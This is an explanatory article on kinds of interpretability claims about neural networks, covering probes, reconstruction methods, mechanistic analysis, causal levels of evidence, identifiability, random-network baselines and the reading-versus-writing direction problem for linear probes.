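# Kinds of interpretability claims about neural networks: mechanistic, reconstructive and concept-based

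## Parameters, activations and concepts: three things a claim can be about

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure but not the method a network ends up using, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. One researcher may claim that a network's internal state carries the information that a text is in French. Another may claim that a paragraph of plain English captures most of that state. A third may claim that certain numbers inside the network produce the French signal, and describe how. Each claim can serve as an answer to "what is the model doing?", but they concern different objects, and any one can be true while the others are false.

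### One sentence through a small transformer

A neural network is a mathematical function, usually written f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the parameters, or weights. These are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. In a language model, x is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each possible next token.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a language model small enough to describe in full. It is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, with four layers and about 67 million parameters. About 39 million of these form a table with one row of 768 numbers for each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary. The other 28 million are in 24 matrices, six per layer.

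Suppose this network receives the sentence "Le chat dort sur le canapé" ("The cat is sleeping on the sofa") and, for simplicity, that each word is one token. The network looks up the row for each word, which gives six vectors of 768 numbers. These are the starting values of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

Each layer then makes two additions to the stream. The attention step moves information between positions. At "canapé", one matrix turns the stream into a query, and at "canapé" and every earlier word two more matrices produce a key and a value. The better a word's key matches the query, the more of that word's value passes through a fourth matrix into the stream at "canapé". Six such units, called heads, work in parallel in every layer. The step that follows, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, treats each position separately.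 One matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, a simple nonlinear function acts on each of the 3,072 alone, and a last matrix brings the result back down to 768. Each of the 3,072 units is a neuron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the general form. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing h for the stream as it enters a layer:

after attention: h′ = h + Attn(h)

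after the MLP: h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each step only adds to the stream, so after the fourth layer the stream equals the original table row plus eight contributions, one from each attention step and one from each MLP. A researcher can therefore ask how much each one contributed. Finally, the network compares the vector at "canapé" with every row of the vocabulary table and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

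Activations are all the numbers the network computes along the way: the stream at each stage, the queries, keys and values, and the 12,288 neuron values at each position. Changing the sentence to English changes the activations but not θ. A claim about activations is therefore about what happens on particular inputs, whereas a claim about parameters is about the machinery that processes all inputs.

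The 768 numbers at one position can also be read as the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction is a vector v of length 1 in that space. Projecting an activation h onto it gives a single number, v·h, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. In two dimensions, with h = (3, 1) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the projection is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. Saying that the network has a "French direction" means at least that this number tends to be high on French text and low on other text. Such a direction need not line up with any one coordinate. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out the individual axes. Inside the MLP, however, the nonlinear function treats each neuron separately, so single neurons there are more likely to mean something by themselves.

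Researchers often call a meaningful direction a feature, but the word is ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that it sometimes refers to a component inside the model and sometimes to a property of the input. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. For "the French feature", the vehicle is a list of 768 numbers and the content is the fact that a text is in French. Here, "feature" means the vehicle, a direction or learned unit that someone proposes as a meaningful part of an activation, and "concept" means the content.

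### Why the numbers do not explain themselves

When developers publish a model's parameters, anyone can read each one exactly, record every activation, repeat any run, and change any number partway through to see what happens. Few sciences have this kind of access to what they study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare it to that of a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and force and can move each atom at will, but they say that understanding of these networks "remains elusive". The 67 million numbers in the small transformer have no labels, and doing the calculation by hand would only reproduce the output.

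Single neurons are the obvious place to look for labels, and sometimes this works. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports a neuron that is active on French text. In a model with 70 million parameters, fixing one such neuron at zero raised the model's prediction error on French sequences by 8% on average and barely changed it on other text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the rise was only 0.2%. The French neuron does not quite match the concept "this text is in French", since it also activates on French names in non-French text.

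Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated to people. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has room for at most 768 directions that are all exactly perpendicular to each other, but for far more that are almost perpendicular. If each feature has one of these directions, reading one feature picks up only a little of each of the others, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once. But the axis of any one neuron then lies partly along many feature directions, so the neuron responds to all of those features. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and researchers dispute the evidence for it. It has still shaped the field's methods, because if it is right, examining neurons one by one will miss most of what the network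 represents.

### Three claims about French

Imagine three teams that each study how the small transformer handles French.

The first team gathers texts in several languages and labels the French ones 1 and the rest 0. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) used the same labelling to find language-specific neurons. The team then records the residual stream after layer 2 and trains a probe, a small classifier that computes w·h + b and labels a text French when the result is positive. If the probe sorts new texts correctly, the team can make the concept-based claim that a concept people chose corresponds to a direction, w, in the activations. This claim concerns one number computed from a vector of 768, and doesn't describe the rest of the vector or explain where the signal came from.

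The second team wants to describe the entire vector, so it uses a natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method at the AI company Anthropic. One language model receives the activation and writes a description, perhaps "simple French sentence about a cat, likely from a children's book". A second language model tries to reproduce the original 768 numbers from that description alone. The closer the result is to the original, the better the evidence for a reconstructive claim, namely that the activation can be rebuilt from something simpler or more readable. The team doesn't have to decide beforehand to look for French. But the score covers the whole vector, so a description could omit the language and still score well if language accounts for little of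 the variation.

The method has revealed real cases of this kind. Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the five transcripts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the descriptions referred to the non-English language well before the model produced any words in it.

Activations can also be rebuilt from representations other than English text. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that people inspect and label the dictionary entries after training, whereas a natural language autoencoder uses an English description in place of the sparse code.

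The third team asks which parameters produce the French signal. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each defined by two vectors, u and v. Applied to an activation h, each piece outputs u scaled by the projection v·h. Suppose the team finds a handful of pieces in the first layer whose v vectors match common French words such as "le" and "sur", and whose u vectors add up to something close to the probe's direction w. Suppose also that when the team removes these pieces, the French signal disappears and the predicted next words stop being French. The team then has the beginnings of a mechanistic claim, which is a claim about which parameters or components carry out a computation, and how. This claim explains why the probe works, which the probe alone could not show. It also takes far more work to establish and can go wrong in more ways.

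Much research falls between the last two levels of ambition. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) studied neurons that respond to German in a 70-million-parameter model that *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had also used. The study held these neurons at their average value on English text and measured the effect on predicting German. It then separated the direct effect, measured with all later components held at their values from an ordinary run, from the indirect effect that passes through those components. This shows the route by which a language signal reaches the output, but not how the weights produce the signal.

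### Starting from parts and starting from roles

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories, divides the field by where researchers begin. In reverse engineering, they start by breaking a network into components, then propose what each one does and test the proposal. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a role, such as telling French from other languages, and look for the components that fill it.

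Researchers can study language neurons by starting from either a role or a neuron. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) starts from the role. It counts how often each neuron becomes active in each language, turns the counts into proportions, and keeps the neurons whose activity falls almost entirely in one or two languages. A researcher can instead start from a neuron and ask what activates it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists neurons with short descriptions of this kind, such as "French connectors or conjunctions" for a neuron in layer 26. This role is narrower than "French", and someone who had only labelled whole texts by language would have had no reason to propose it.

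The main argument for starting from parts is that a probe can find only concepts that somebody has thought of and defined well enough to build a dataset. Networks do not always use the concepts that people would. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with a Fourier transform. Researchers understood the transformer's method only in retrospect, so nobody would have built a probe for it in advance.

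Starting from parts is also difficult because someone must first decide what the parts are. Neurons, attention heads and layers are easy to identify but do not correspond well to functions. Sharkey and colleagues speak of carving a network "at its joints". Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to do this, and argue that different divisions suit different purposes, as ecology and cell biology do in the study of living things. In practice, researchers also mix the two starting points. Work on circuits, the subsets of components said to produce a behaviour, resembles reverse engineering but usually begins with a task defined by a person, which is a concept-based step.

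### What "mechanistic" means

The word "mechanistic" has at least four uses, which *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes. Whether the French probe counts as mechanistic depends on which use is meant.

| Use | What it covers | Does the French probe count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside the network | No, a probe finds a correlation |
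| Broad technical | Any work that describes a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work from the mechanistic interpretability community | Only if its authors belong to it |
| Broad cultural | Any work on interpretability in AI | Yes |

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. The term first appeared in public in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in 2020. When the work moved from images to language, researchers in natural language processing had already been using probes and studying neurons for years. The mechanistic interpretability researchers published mostly on blogs and forums, and the label came to refer to the group as much as the method. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular 2022 guide that counted activation patching (replacing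 an activation in one run with the activation from another) as mechanistic and credited a particular paper with it, but classed that same paper as not mechanistic.

Researchers disagree on the technical sense of "mechanistic". Sharkey and colleagues treat concept-based work as one branch of mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues require both engagement with a model's internals and a causal claim, so they count a probe as mechanistic only once someone uses its direction to intervene. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard, requiring a falsifiable explanation that refers to real entities in the model and follows an unbroken causal chain from input to output. They explicitly say that this standard separates mechanistic from concept-based interpretability.

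The "reconstructive" category groups methods whose main evidence is how closely a rebuilt activation matches the original. None of these schemes includes it, and many researchers call the same methods "mechanistic". Barez and colleagues, for instance, list both sparse autoencoders and the translation of activations into text as mechanistic. The argument for a separate name is that, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, dictionary methods decompose the activations that enter and leave a network's mechanisms, not the mechanisms themselves. The boundary is not sharp, since a transcoder, a sparse model that predicts a layer's output from its input, imitates a computation as well as rebuilding an activation. Bushnaq and colleagues also use a reconstruction score, but theirs measures whether the network's final output is preserved when they remove pieces of its weights, so it is evidence about parameters.

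## What evidence a claim needs: correlation, intervention and uniqueness

If a probe reliably picks out French text, some pattern in the network's activations correlates with the text being French. This correlation doesn't show that the network uses the pattern, and other patterns might have worked just as well for the probe. Both problems are familiar from statistics and the study of causation, and interpretability researchers have started to borrow vocabulary from those fields.

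The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels, often called the causal ladder. Association questions are about whether two things vary together. Intervention questions are about what happens to one thing when someone changes another. Counterfactual questions are about how a particular past case would have gone if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not generally answer questions at a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability in *Position*, and argue that results often fail to generalise because researchers make claims at a higher level than their evidence.

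### Positive sentiment at three levels

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language model handles positive sentiment in film reviews.

**Association.** In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a linear probe reads the activations at layer 12 and correctly labels 92% of new texts as positive or negative. This supports the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that the network itself represents or computes sentiment there, because the information may be present without any later layer using it.

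**Intervention.** The researcher takes the probe's direction w and adds a multiple of it, αw, to the activation h at layer 12 while the model runs. Pearl writes such a change as do(h := h + αw), to distinguish setting a value from observing it. Suppose this raises the probability that the model completes "The film was" with "great" from 60% to 90%, and lowers the probability of "awful" from 40% to 10%. This shows that adding the vector at this layer makes "great" more likely on the prompts tested. It does not show that the model uses w to represent sentiment. The vector may mix sentiment with other concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the effect may vanish on other kinds of prompt.

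In one run without the added vector, the model wrote "awful". A **counterfactual** claim would be that the same run would have produced "great" with the vector. The 90% figure does not establish this, because it describes fresh runs. Pearl's method for counterfactuals has three steps. Abduction uses what happened to infer the background conditions of this case, action makes the change, and prediction works out the result with those conditions held fixed.

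Here the background condition is the random draw that selects a word. Suppose the program draws a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and writes "awful" whenever u is below 0.4. Since this run produced "awful", u was below 0.4. Adding the vector lowers the cutoff to 0.1. A quarter of the values below 0.4 are also below 0.1, so with the vector added, this run would have had a 25% chance of still producing "awful" and a 75% chance of producing "great" instead.

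But a different program could write "awful" when u is above 0.6 in the normal run and when u is below 0.1 in the altered one. It would produce the same 40% and 10%, yet every run that wrote "awful" would have written "great" if altered. Interventions on fresh runs can't distinguish the two programs, however many runs are used. A counterfactual claim therefore needs a structural model, an account of how each quantity is computed from the others and from the background conditions.

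*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) provides such a model for the random choice of words. It describes sampling as adding random noise to each token's score and choosing the highest total. The method infers noise that fits the observed text, then generates the text again with the same noise after an intervention. Comparing the two texts showed that commonly used interventions have considerable unwanted side effects. Even a successful counterfactual about one review would not support conclusions about other reviews without further assumptions.

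Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about networks unverifiable at present because activation patching carries out only the action step. This seems too pessimistic for raw activations. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, treat the network's own computation as the structural model, with only the inputs coming from outside. Anyone with the weights can therefore check a counterfactual by rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to verify. Nobody has equations relating sentiment to topic, tone and everything else in a review, so it is unclear what should stay fixed when only sentiment changes.

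### Estimands and identifiability

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question asked. For the probe, it is the accuracy with which a linear classifier can read sentiment from layer 12 across all reviews of a given kind. For the intervention, it is the change in the probability of "great". An estimator is a procedure that approximates the estimand from limited data, such as training the probe on 1,000 reviews and scoring it on 1,000 others. The question "Does the model use sentiment?" does not specify an estimand, and the 92% accuracy and the rise of 30 percentage points measure different ones.

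An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that seem identical when looked at, weighed or picked up, but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, if every positive review in a dataset is about a comedy and every negative one is about a horror film, the hypotheses "w tracks sentiment" and "w tracks genre" belong to one equivalence class. A few positive reviews of horror films might separate them, but more reviews of the same kind would not.

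An answer is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions single it out. Joshi and colleagues call an estimand identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class and different values for different classes. Measuring it then reveals which class contains the true hypothesis, but not which hypothesis in that class is true. That is enough when the hypotheses in a class differ only in ways that don't matter, such as whether a feature is number 7 or number 12 on a list.

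A claim can be wrong even when it rests on the right kind of evidence. For example, an intervention may show conclusively that one set of components can produce a behaviour without ruling out that another set could too.

### Two perfect descriptions of one activation

Reconstructive claims are especially exposed to this problem, and two numbers are enough to show why. The activation (3, 1) can be written in two ways:

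(3, 1) = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

Both descriptions rebuild the activation perfectly. If someone labels (1, 0) "positive sentiment" and (0, 1) "about food", the first description means strongly positive and slightly about food, while the second uses directions that each blend the two concepts. The two pairs of directions reconstruct every activation equally well, because any activation (a, b) equals (a + b)/2 times (1, 1) plus (a − b)/2 times (1, −1).

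The same holds for any autoencoder, a network that compresses or re-expresses its input and then rebuilds it. Let the encoder r turn an activation x into hidden values r(x), and let the decoder q turn those back into an activation. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − q(r(x))‖². Now choose any invertible function m, which may rotate, stretch or even bend the space of hidden values. Use m⁻¹ after the encoder and m before the decoder:

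q(m(m⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

The output and the error are unchanged for every input, but the hidden values have changed from r(x) to m⁻¹(r(x)), and a unit that tracked one concept may now track a mixture. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a low reconstruction error alone is therefore no reason to attach a meaning to any single hidden unit.

Researchers usually respond by preferring sparse descriptions, which use few directions. This removes many of the alternatives but does not always favour the same answer. The activation (3, 0) needs one direction from the first pair or two from the second, while (2, 2) needs two from the first or one from the second. Which pair is sparser therefore depends on the activations the network tends to produce, and several sparse solutions may score about equally well. Some theorems guarantee a unique answer, but only under extra assumptions about the data.

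How much uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. A linear probe works equally well on either description of (3, 1), because it can add 2 and 1 to recover the original first coordinate. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model also requires that the directions for a concept do not mix with those for unrelated concepts. Editing one piece of knowledge may require every coordinate to be separately identifiable.

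Claims about mechanisms can also be non-unique because networks often contain backups. Méloux and colleagues analyse a tiny system in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Let X = 1 mean that a review is positive. An explanation that keeps only A and fixes B at 0 gives the right output for every review. So does one that keeps only B and fixes A at 0, or one that keeps both. The two single-node explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't decide between them.

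Removing one node at a time is even more misleading here. Removing either A or B leaves the output unchanged because the other still carries the signal, so neither appears to be a cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, identifies this as a general weakness of counterfactual tests. He adds that dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. One component may affect a second, which affects a third, without the first affecting the third, so a series of pairwise tests does not establish a path through the network.

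A different intervention distinguishes the explanations in the small example. When the researcher sets A to 1 on a negative review, the output becomes positive. The explanation that keeps only B predicts no change, so it must be wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that keeps only A in the same way, which leaves only the explanation with both nodes. In a large network, however, researchers rarely know in advance where the backups are or which interventions would reveal them.

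### Six levels of claim about a feature

The causal ladder has no separate level for uniqueness. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale with six levels of claim about a feature.

| Level | What the evidence must show | Example for positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a predictor that ignores the activation | A probe beats always guessing the more common label |
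| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy | A linear probe recovers 95% of the variation in sentiment |
| 3. Identification | The method recovers the feature's direction itself, up to order, sign and scale | Blends of sentiment and topic no longer fit the evidence |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation | Reviews continue as before |
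| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing the feature makes completions less positive by the proposed route |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts counterfactuals that nobody used to construct it | It predicts the effect of a new intervention on a new review |

Although the levels are numbered, Shi and colleagues explicitly say that they do not form a chain of logical implications. For example, a feature's value can be accessible even when its direction is not identifiable, and a substitute can preserve a model's behaviour while computing it differently.

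Accessibility also depends on the decoder. In an example from the survey, two independent features, each present with a small probability p, are encoded in a single number h. The first adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately reads both features correctly unless they occur together. At p = 0.05, it recovers about 95% of the variation in each. The best linear decoder recovers exactly half of it, however rare the features are. A failed linear probe therefore does not show that a concept is absent.

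### How published claims compare with their evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot audit of 186 claims about model internals from 50 papers dating from 2021 to 2026. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 read each paper, extracted the claims and rated each one twice on the causal ladder. The first rating was the level that the method can establish, such as association for a probe or intervention for activation patching. The second was the level that the wording suggests. "Is decodable from" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording was rated higher than its method. People defined the levels and reviewed the worked examples that guided the model.

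Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 86 (46.5%) had no gap, 76 (41.1%) had a gap of one level and 23 (12.4%) had a gap of two. So 53.5% of the claims can be read as stronger than their evidence, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. Treating conventional phrases such as "the circuit" more leniently lowered the figure to 47.0%. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts does not seem to be the explanation. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%.

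The audit's weak point is the reliability of its ratings. Seven AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, rated the same claims from the same instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method but 0.56 for the level of the wording, which is below the threshold of 0.6 that they had set beforehand. It was only 0.11 for the raters' confidence in their own judgments. The original rater was less confident about claims with larger gaps, but since the raters agreed so little on confidence, this pattern may be specific to that model.

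The share of claims with a gap varied from 34.4% to 65.6% across the seven models. Claude Opus 4.5 itself found 41.9% with a fixed prompt instead of an interactive session. The word "encodes" also counts as a counterfactual claim in the audit's instructions but as a claim of association in the paper's checklist for authors. "About half" is a fair report of the main analysis, but a different and equally reasonable rater might have found a third or two thirds.

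Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the audit's result as evidence that the underlying findings are untrustworthy. One of the papers they used to calibrate the ratings uses strong language, and several groups have replicated its results. The audit measures what a reader could conclude from the wording.

In *Position*, a separate paper despite the shared title, Lin and Liu (2026) report a smaller audit of assumptions instead of verbs. They searched the main text of ten well-known papers for the conditions under which the papers' causal claims would follow. None had a section devoted to these conditions, although six discussed them in part. Five gave a performance score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's output, instead of stating the conditions. In a follow-up on 30 papers, two human coders found that between 19 and 26 did this, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the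 coders' disagreements. The coders read only abstracts and basic publication details, so the ten full-text readings are better evidence of what the papers leave out. But Lin and Liu chose those ten papers deliberately, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field.

### The dead salmon

A carefully worded claim can still be wrong if the pattern it describes is an artefact. In one demonstration, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to social emotions. A scan involves thousands of measurements, and if researchers test each one without correcting for the number of tests, some will look like responses by chance.

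Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability methods can produce false findings, much as an fMRI analysis once found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations from networks with random weights, using methods such as probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which needs a null comparison and a statement of uncertainty.

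For the null comparison, a researcher applies the same method to B networks with the same architecture and random weights. The p-value is then:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If three of them match or beat the trained network, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04.

Méloux and colleagues tried this by training linear probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, an older Google language model, and of 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. By this test, the 92% accuracy in the earlier example might not reflect anything the model had learned. A random network still gives different words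 different vectors, so the probe itself can learn which words tend to appear in favourable reviews.

Other concepts did better. For parts of speech, BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, probes using only the word vectors explained about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude. Keeping those vectors but randomising the layers above them reduced the figure to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than 38%, so training had added to the geographic information already in the word vectors.

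Explanations also change with the analyst's choices, which is a reason to state uncertainty. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that evidence about circuits flips at a rate of about 0.73 under different but defensible analyses. Standardising the metric, the most influential choice, removed only about 0.14 of that. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting a range of explanations, for instance by repeating the analysis with other random seeds, datasets and interventions. When several explanations fit equally well, they recommend reporting all of them.

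Interpretability resembles brain imaging in that both fields search a huge number of measurements for patterns and can easily find some where there is nothing to explain. But a random network does pass on information about its input, whereas a dead fish has no thoughts about social situations. The sentiment probe on random BERT does show that sentiment is decodable, but it would be a mistake to attribute this to training. Networks are also much easier to study than brains, because researchers can produce as many random copies as they like, and some null comparisons take no more computation than a single run of the model.

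The more serious difference is that correcting for multiple tests solved the salmon problem, but no similar correction resolves non-uniqueness. More data and better error bars cannot help us choose between the two descriptions of (3, 1), since both rebuild every activation exactly. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this and regard non-identifiability as the root of many of the field's failures. Their remedy is to restrict the explanations under consideration or to add interventions that separate them, as setting A to 1 did in the small example.

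Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the better methods are already statistical remedies, such as limiting a probe's capacity or comparing it with a random baseline. This is their answer to researchers who would respond to bad results by calling for better methods, not more statistics. Researchers who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm, which research should aim to find, have a stronger objection. They may be right, but they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Méloux and colleagues do exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

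## Reading a concept from activations with a probe

Researchers usually support a concept-based claim by training a probe. Choosing the examples and interpreting the score are harder than fitting the probe, which is routine statistics.

### How to build a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the small transformer's residual stream carries the concept "this text is in French". The procedure has five steps.

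1. Define the concept precisely enough that two people would give the same labels. For instance, decide whether an English sentence full of French names counts.
2. Collect examples and label them, with y = 1 for French and y = 0 for the rest. The two groups should differ in language and in as little else as possible.
3. Run each text through the network and record the residual stream at one layer. Each token has its own vector, so either pick one position, such as the last token, or average over several.
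4. Use part of the data to find a direction that separates the two groups.
5. Measure how well it separates examples that played no part in the fitting or in the choice of layer.

For step 4, a logistic probe turns an activation h into a probability:

P(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the direction w and the number b to minimise the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), usually plus a penalty λ‖w‖² that discourages large weights. The alternative is the difference of means, which needs no training:

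u = (mean of h over French texts) − (mean of h over other texts)

The score of a new text is then u·h, and the researcher labels the text French if its score is above the midpoint between the two groups' average scores.

The held-out test in step 5 is essential because, with 768 coordinates, a linear classifier can separate almost any 500 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers often report the test result as an AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the probe usually scores negative examples higher than positive ones.

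### Concept activation vectors

In an early and influential version of this method, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2017) studied how much a concept such as "striped" matters when a network classifies a photo as a zebra. They trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on striped images from those on random images. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and has length 1.

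The next step uses the rest of the network. Let g(h) be the network's score for "zebra", written as a function of the activation h at the chosen layer. The directional derivative measures how fast that score changes as h moves a tiny distance ε along v:

S = lim (ε → 0) [g(h + εv) − g(h)] / ε = ∇g(h)·v

The TCAV score (short for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 out of 100 photos, the score is 0.8.

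Even an arbitrary set of pictures produces a vector v and therefore a score. So Kim and colleagues trained v many times, typically 500, with different random images as the negative examples, and kept a concept only if its average score differed significantly from 0.5. This test removed a "dotted" vector that had scored highly for zebras at one layer. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a comparison with vectors that separate one random set of images from another. The average score of these vectors is often very close to 0.5, but it is safer to measure it.

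Kim and colleagues also tested the method on networks whose reliance on a concept they could measure separately. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often a caption was wrong. They measured how much each network relied on the image by its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, every network relied mainly on the image, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high in all of them. For cucumbers, reliance on the image grew as the captions became less reliable, and the score rose too. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps for the same networks identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

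The score counts a barely positive derivative as much as a large one, and *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that this can give the score a large variance. More fundamentally, v may be the wrong direction to move in, because it comes from a classifier trained to separate examples.

### Reading directions and writing directions

A two-number activation shows the problem. Let

h = (c + n, n)

where c is the concept, equal to +1 or −1, and n is unrelated noise with an average of zero. The probe w = (1, −1) reads the concept perfectly:

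w·h = (c + n) − n = c

Yet the second coordinate contains no information about c. When c changes from −1 to +1 and n stays the same, h moves by (2, 0). The network therefore encodes the concept along (1, 0). The probe gives the second coordinate a weight of −1 only because subtracting it cancels the noise in the first.

Conversely, the direction along which c is written is a poor one for reading it. Projecting h onto (1, 0) gives c + n, and if n follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the sign of c + n matches c only about 69% of the time. A later layer that uses c would recover it more accurately by reading along (1, −1), even though an earlier layer wrote it along (1, 0).

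Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used essentially this example to warn brain researchers. In their version, one sensor records a brain signal plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the distractor. A surgeon who assumed that large classifier weights show where the signal comes from might cut in the wrong place. In a second example, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to the channel that carries no information about the condition. That channel has a correlation of 0.04 with the correct label, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

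Haufe and colleagues call the reading direction a filter and the writing direction a pattern, and show how to get from one to the other. For a single probe w, the pattern is

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In other words, each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's output, divided by the variance of that output. In the example, the probe's output is c. The first coordinate has a covariance of 1 with c (when both values of c are equally common) and the second has a covariance of 0, so a = (1, 0). Brain researchers still use this correction, for instance in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

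The difference of means also gives the writing direction here. The average activation is (1, 0) when c = 1 and (−1, 0) when c = −1, so the difference is (2, 0). But this depends on n being unrelated to c. If n averages 0.5 when c = 1 and −0.5 when c = −1, the difference becomes (3, 1), which mixes the directions of c and n. The probe (1, −1) still reads c perfectly.

The distinction also matters for TCAV. Suppose the network's output depends only on the second coordinate, so c has no influence on it. The gradient is (0, 1), and its dot product with the reading direction (1, −1) is −1 for every input. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which wrongly suggests that the concept always lowers the output. Retraining with new random examples would not expose the error, because the classifier would keep finding the same direction. With the writing direction (1, 0), the derivative is correctly zero. The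 difference between the two directions may also help explain why, as Joshi and colleagues mention, a probe can be accurate even when adding its direction to the activations doesn't reliably change behaviour.

### Why decoding does not show use

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the network works. One reason is that the probe learns the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from its activation. In the control task, the probes instead predicted a random tag that was assigned to each word in the vocabulary and stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can do well only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Their measure, selectivity,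 is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

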